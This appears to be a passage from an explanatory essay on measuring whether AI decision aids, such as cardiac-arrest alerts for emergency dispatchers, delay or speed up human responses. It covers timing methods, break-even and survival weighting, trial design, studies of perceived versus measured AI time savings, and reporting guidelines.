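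The clock should start at the event that puts somebody in danger and stop at the action that protects them. For a cardiac arrest, that means from the collapse to the first chest compression. Nobody logs the moment of collapse, so evaluators need a substitute whose timing the aid cannot affect. The time when staff first suspect the condition, as in the trial of septic shock alerts for children, is a poor choice because the aid may lead them to suspect it earlier.

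| Emergency | Event | Practical start | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | Collapse | Call connects | First chest compression |
| Sepsis | Infection starts to damage organs | Arrival at hospital | First dose of antibiotics |
| Aircraft conflict | Paths start to converge | Moment when a replay of the radar data first predicts the conflict | One aircraft starts to turn, climb or descend |
| Mistaken trade | Trader enters the order | Order's timestamp | Exchange confirms the cancellation |

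An evaluation that stops timing too early overstates how much the aid helps. In the English chest X-ray trial, reports came 13 hours sooner but cancer treatment did not start measurably earlier.

It also helps to log when the output was ready, when it appeared on the screen, and when the person responded to it. These times separate added latency, which a faster computer reduces, from verification burden, which a shorter message may reduce.

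### Counting every case

An alert can help only in emergencies that trigger it, but the aid can slow work on any case. It may delay the response to an emergency it misses if staff are reassured by the lack of an alert. An evaluation should therefore report times separately for true alerts, false alerts, missed emergencies and ordinary cases with no alert. The Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts reported times only for true alerts.

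The stored call lengths could fill only part of that gap. The lengths of the arrest calls that Blomberg and colleagues analysed had a standard deviation of about 3.4 minutes. If calls with false alerts vary as much, comparing all 4,283 of them would estimate the added time to within about 12 seconds. That would be enough to detect a loss of half a minute but not one of five seconds. Measuring the time from the alert, visible or hidden, to the decision about the ambulance would remove much of the irrelevant variation.

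Randomising call by call can also hide delays that the aid causes for other callers. If a false alert holds up a dispatcher, the next caller waits longer, whichever group that caller is in, so the delay raises waits in both groups and largely cancels out of the comparison. Switching the aid on and off for whole shifts, in random order, would keep most of the delay in the group that caused it. This needs more data, because calls within a shift resemble one another, but it can detect waits that the aid moves to other people. The evaluator still has to record those waits, including any that fall outside the usual statistics, as with Seattle's nurse-ordered ambulances.

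### Late, wrong and missing answers

An aid can make the mean response time worse by helping people catch cases they would otherwise have missed, because missed cases aren't included in the mean. In the Copenhagen group with visible alerts, dispatchers recognised 296 cardiac arrests after an average of 103 seconds and missed 22. If a better alert had led them to recognise ten of those 22, each after five minutes, the mean would have risen to 109 seconds, and the alert would appear to have slowed them by six seconds.

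Plotting the share of all emergencies in which the right action had started by each second avoids this problem. Late, wrong and missing answers all count as failures until somebody takes the right action. Blomberg and colleagues plotted a version of this curve, but they treated calls that ended without recognition as censored, which removed them from the calculation from that point on. Censoring suits patients who leave a study early and might still have the event later. A dispatcher can no longer recognise an arrest after the call has ended, so those calls should stay in the denominator.

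The same curve shows the tail delay, but estimating the tail takes a lot of data. If delays follow an exponential distribution, estimating the cut-off for the slowest 5% as precisely as the mean takes 19 times as many cases. The mean and standard deviation of an exponential distribution are equal, and Copenhagen's recognition times come close, with a mean of about 102 seconds and a standard deviation of about 96. If those times are exponential, a trial of Copenhagen's size could estimate the difference between the two groups' slowest-5% cut-offs only to within about 67 seconds. Small trials should still report the tail, with its uncertainty interval, so that later studies can pool the results.

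Measures of correctness also have to include cases that are not emergencies. A dispatcher who declared every caller to be in cardiac arrest after ten seconds would identify every arrest quickly, but would also send help to people who didn't need it. Unneeded responses therefore belong in the same results table as the times.

### Breaking even in Copenhagen

Suppose each alert costs a Copenhagen dispatcher five seconds. This is an assumption, and a generous one for a protocol that asked them to repeat two questions. With a positive predictive value of 17.8%, the model raises 5.6 alerts for each true one, so the true alert has to save enough time to pay for all of them:

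Break-even saving = 5 s ÷ 0.178 ≈ 28 s

This is more than the 20 seconds that dispatchers could have gained by following every alert at once, so even then the aid would lose time, counted in plain seconds. It would save time only if each alert took less than about 3.6 seconds.

The 28 seconds include the five spent on the true alert itself. A trial that compares recognition times has already subtracted those five seconds, so its result should be compared with the remaining 23.

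Plain seconds are the wrong unit here, though, because nearly all the lost seconds fall on people whose hearts are beating. Let *c* be the seconds that each alert costs, *p* the positive predictive value, and *w* the harm from a second's delay in a cardiac arrest, relative to the harm from a second's delay on a call with a false alert. Then:

Break-even saving = *c* × (1 + (1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* × *w*))

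| Weight of a second in a cardiac arrest (*w*) | Saving needed per true alert |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28 s |
| 2 | 17 s |
| 9 | 7.6 s |
| 110 | 5.2 s |

The 20-second saving is enough if the weight is above 1.5. The saving must be at least five seconds however large the weight is, because the arrest patient also waits while the dispatcher reads the alert.

### Where the weights come from

The last two weights in the table come from a rough survival calculation. Larsen and colleagues fitted a line in which a patient with a shockable heart rhythm loses 5.5 percentage points of survival chance per minute without treatment. About a fifth of the Copenhagen patients had such a rhythm. Assuming that delay made no difference to the others, which is probably too pessimistic, the average patient lost 1.1 points per minute.

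The false alerts are harder to value because nobody has published what was wrong with those callers. Suppose they all had sepsis with a 20% risk of death. At the rate Seymour and colleagues found in New York, a minute's delay raises each caller's risk of death by about 0.01 percentage points, and 1.1 ÷ 0.01 gives a weight of 110. If they were all in septic shock and got worse at Kumar's rate, a minute's delay raises the risk by about 0.13 points, and the weight is about 9. The real callers had a mixture of conditions. Some conditions get worse faster than septic shock, and many barely change in an hour.

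The weight therefore depends heavily on the assumptions, but any weight from 9 to 110 leads to the same conclusion for a quiet hour, because the saving needed stays between five and eight seconds, well below the possible 20. In a busy hour, the weight does affect the conclusion. At 4.5 calls a minute in the ten-person centre described earlier, each extra second on a call adds about nine seconds to other callers' waits. If those callers are as ill as the ones with false alerts, the saving needed rises to 7.5 seconds at a weight of 110 and to 36 seconds at a weight of 9.

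If harm is measured in survival, missed cardiac arrests can be included in the same calculation. Suppose dispatchers had spent five seconds on every visible alert and then followed it. Also assume that recognising a missed arrest raises survival by three percentage points.

| Effect in the visible-alert group | Change in expected survivors |
|---|---|
| 296 arrests recognised 15 s sooner | +0.8 |
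| 22 missed arrests recognised | +0.7 |
| 2,122 false alerts, 5 s each | −0.02 to −0.2 |

The missed arrests matter almost as much as the speed, and the time spent reading false alerts matters little. The table omits a more serious harm. Following those false alerts would have upgraded the response on roughly 750 calls, and an ambulance or physician sent to one patient is unavailable to another. The aid would still do more good than harm unless each upgrade lowered other people's chances of survival by an average of nearly 0.2 percentage points. An evaluator could estimate this effect from dispatch records, and doing so probably deserves more effort than timing the pop-ups.

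Time is a proxy for harm, and working out how much weight to give it shows how good a proxy it is. Where no evidence links delay to harm, as with kidney injury alerts, the right weight may be close to zero. Survival alone is too narrow a measure for some conditions, such as stroke, where the weight should also include disability.

### The largest acceptable delay

A trial that finds no significant delay may have been too small to detect one. A non-inferiority trial addresses this by setting a margin in advance, which here is the largest acceptable delay. The aid passes only if the whole confidence interval for the delay lies below the margin. Setting the margin beforehand matters because an organisation that has paid for an aid and then measures a 12-second delay can easily persuade itself that 15 seconds is acceptable.

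The confidence interval for the difference in Copenhagen recognition times ran from 14 seconds faster with alerts to 17 seconds slower. The aid would have passed with a 20-second margin and failed with a 10-second one. But a 20-second margin makes little sense for an aid that could save at most 20 seconds.

The margin should depend on how much the aid helps. Suppose an aid gets dispatchers to recognise half of the arrests they now miss, or 11 of all 318 arrests. If recognition raises survival by three percentage points in each of those 11, average survival across all arrests rises by about 0.10 points. Each second of delay lowers survival by 0.018 points, so a six-second delay across all arrests would cancel the benefit. A five-second margin would preserve a little of it.

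A five-second delay is very hard to test for. The table's figures are for a trial with an 80% chance of success, assuming that the aid causes no delay and that recognition times vary as they did in Copenhagen.

| Margin | Arrests needed per group | Time at Copenhagen's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 360 | 1.5 years |
| 10 s | 1,450 | 6 years |
| 5 s | 5,800 | 24 years |

Several centres could pool their calls. They could also use simulation: because much of the variation comes from the callers, each dispatcher could handle matched simulated calls with and without the aid. If the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 30 seconds, about 280 pairs would be enough for a five-second margin. Simulation can rule out an aid that is plainly too slow before anyone installs it, though it can't reproduce a real caller's panic.

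Some aids delay users on purpose, such as one that requires a pause before a very large trade. For these, the evaluator should set the intended delay in advance and judge the aid by the errors it prevents. Any delay beyond that still counts against the aid.

### Busy hours and failures

Queues grow steeply near full capacity, so the test should use the busiest hours of the past year, with the staff who were on duty, and run until the queue clears. It should also use the cases from those hours, because an unusual mix of patients can raise the number of alerts per case, as COVID-19 did at Michigan.

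An aid can fail by stopping, by running late or by being wrong. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers did not know whether the model was running on a call unless an alert appeared. This helped the trial because it kept them from behaving differently when they knew the model was on. In routine use it could be dangerous, because a dispatcher who relies on the alerts may think the patient's heart is beating when there is no alert only because the server has stopped. After staff have got used to the aid, a test should switch it off without notice and compare their times with those from before they had it.

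An evaluation needs to test wrong AI output separately, because an average over all cases would hide how much it worsens people's performance. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated how worried they were about patients in ten past intensive care cases. With the most accurate AI predictions, they distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than without AI. With the most misleading predictions, they did 96% to 120% worse, where a fall of 100% would mean they could no longer tell the two apart.

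The researchers recommend testing people with strong, mediocre and poor AI output and reporting the results for each separately. They developed this method, called Joint Activity Testing, and their experiment measured judgment rather than time, but the same design would work for measuring time. Two levels of workload and three states of the aid (right, wrong and switched off) make six conditions, which a few simulator sessions could probably cover.

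### Why opinions are not enough

Asking staff whether an aid saves them time is much easier than any of this, but their answers can be badly wrong. The best-known example is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR gave 16 software developers 246 real tasks in large projects they knew well and randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task.

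| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers were reasonably good at judging time in general, and their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They went wrong when they compared a task they had done with AI to a version without AI that they had never done. In Becker and colleagues' study, developers reported their own time on each task, and most also recorded their screens. They only had to say how long the task took, because the randomisation supplied the comparison. In the recordings, developers using AI spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it.

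The 19% slowdown is out of date as a description of AI tools. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. Tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and newly recruited developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). The true gain is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of developers kept some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but considers these data very weak evidence of how much.

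Hospitals could run into the same problem. Once staff like an aid, they may avoid shifts without it or ignore the randomisation, so the best time for a trial is before the aid becomes routine.

The most recent figures are again opinions. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, 349 technical workers reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI. METR warns that developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. Detailed logs do not fully solve the problem if nobody works without the aid. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model used 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time saving was 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper bound.

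Clinicians show a milder version of the gap between perceived and measured time. Adler-Milstein, DeMasi and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes*, studied outpatient physicians in San Francisco who had chosen to use software that drafts notes from recorded visits. Of the 252 who answered a survey, 86.5% thought it reduced their documentation time. Documentation time logged by the record system also fell, from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour across all 310 physicians in the study. But the savings physicians perceived were not significantly associated with the changes in their logged time (odds ratio 0.975, P = .14). A physician whose time had not changed still had a 31% predicted chance of reporting a significant decrease.

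So the average opinion was right about the direction of the effect, but individual opinions were a poor guide to who had benefited. Adler-Milstein and colleagues suggest that the software may have reduced mental effort, which can feel like saving time. Reduced effort is a benefit, but it does not get treatment to a patient sooner.

Logs need interpretation too. HealthManagement (2026) reports that a study of 8,581 clinicians linked AI scribes to 13.4 fewer minutes a day in the record system, with no significant fall in after-hours work. The article suggests that checking the AI's drafts absorbed much of the saving. This is possible, but clinicians normally check drafts inside the record system, so the 13.4 minutes should already account for most of that work. The saving may instead have come during the day. Randomisation would help with such questions, and at least one trial has combined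 it with logs. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes or to usual care, and used logged writing time as the main outcome.

Neither the developers in METR's study nor these physicians were handling emergencies, so errors in emergency work may be larger or smaller than theirs. Still, a dispatcher who has just talked a caller through chest compressions is unlikely to know whether an alert saved or added ten seconds.

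### What the guidelines and the EU AI Act ask

The main reporting guidelines for medical AI have no item on whether an aid made people act sooner. One of them, DECIDE-AI, covers early studies of decision aids in live clinical use. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its checklist of 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI. The checklist includes the "timing of its use", meaning the point in the clinical process at which staff use the aid, along with changes to the workflow, disagreements between users and the aid, and users' learning curves. A study could report all of this without measuring delay.

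CONSORT-AI, the reporting guideline for randomised trials of AI interventions, adds 14 items to the general CONSORT checklist, and none concerns time. According to *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, investigators should report any analysis of performance errors, which can include a failure to produce any output. A late output could reasonably count as an error too, but investigators decide what to include. Under the general checklist, investigators should report all important harms or unintended effects in each group. They could report delay from false alerts under that item if they measured it.

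Adding an item on time to a reporting guideline would help only if researchers followed it. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) checked 74 trial reports against CONSORT-AI in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*. Only 36.5% fully reported performance errors and 33.8% fully reported how people interacted with the AI when handling its input, under a strict standard that required a report to answer every part of an item. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues found that 19 glaucoma studies covered an average of 30.3% of DECIDE-AI's AI-specific items, though some came out before the guideline. Journals could do more by requiring a short table showing when timing starts and stops, the time per false alert and the tail delay.

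The EU AI Act treats software that prioritises emergency calls or triages emergency patients as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding the output or stopping the system. It also mentions automation bias, but AI Frontiers criticises it for not examining how AI shapes people's decisions. Article 14 sets no time limit for oversight that providers could design for, and it does not require anyone to measure how long oversight takes. A regulator could still read "effectively" as including enough time to intervene.

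### Learning and rushing

An early trial may include people who are still learning to use the aid. Adler-Milstein and colleagues left out the first four weeks for this reason. In Copenhagen, a dispatcher would have seen only two or three alerts in that time, so for a rare emergency the practice period should depend on the number of alerts rather than weeks. Simulated alerts can shorten the practice period.

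A slowdown doesn't always happen because people are still learning the tool, though. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with the main AI tool. People can also respond less with more exposure, as the Taiwanese doctors did with prescription alerts. An evaluation should report times separately for early and late use, and repeat the measurement after a year.

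Publishing times can also change how people work. If managers judge dispatchers by how quickly they clear alerts, dispatchers will clear them without reading, and the aid will appear to take less time while becoming useless. Managers should use the times to make decisions about the aid, not to appraise staff. Evaluators can also insert a few simulated emergencies and check how many of those alerts staff still act on. If the clearing time falls from five seconds to two and staff also catch a smaller share of the simulated emergencies, they may be clearing alerts without reading them.
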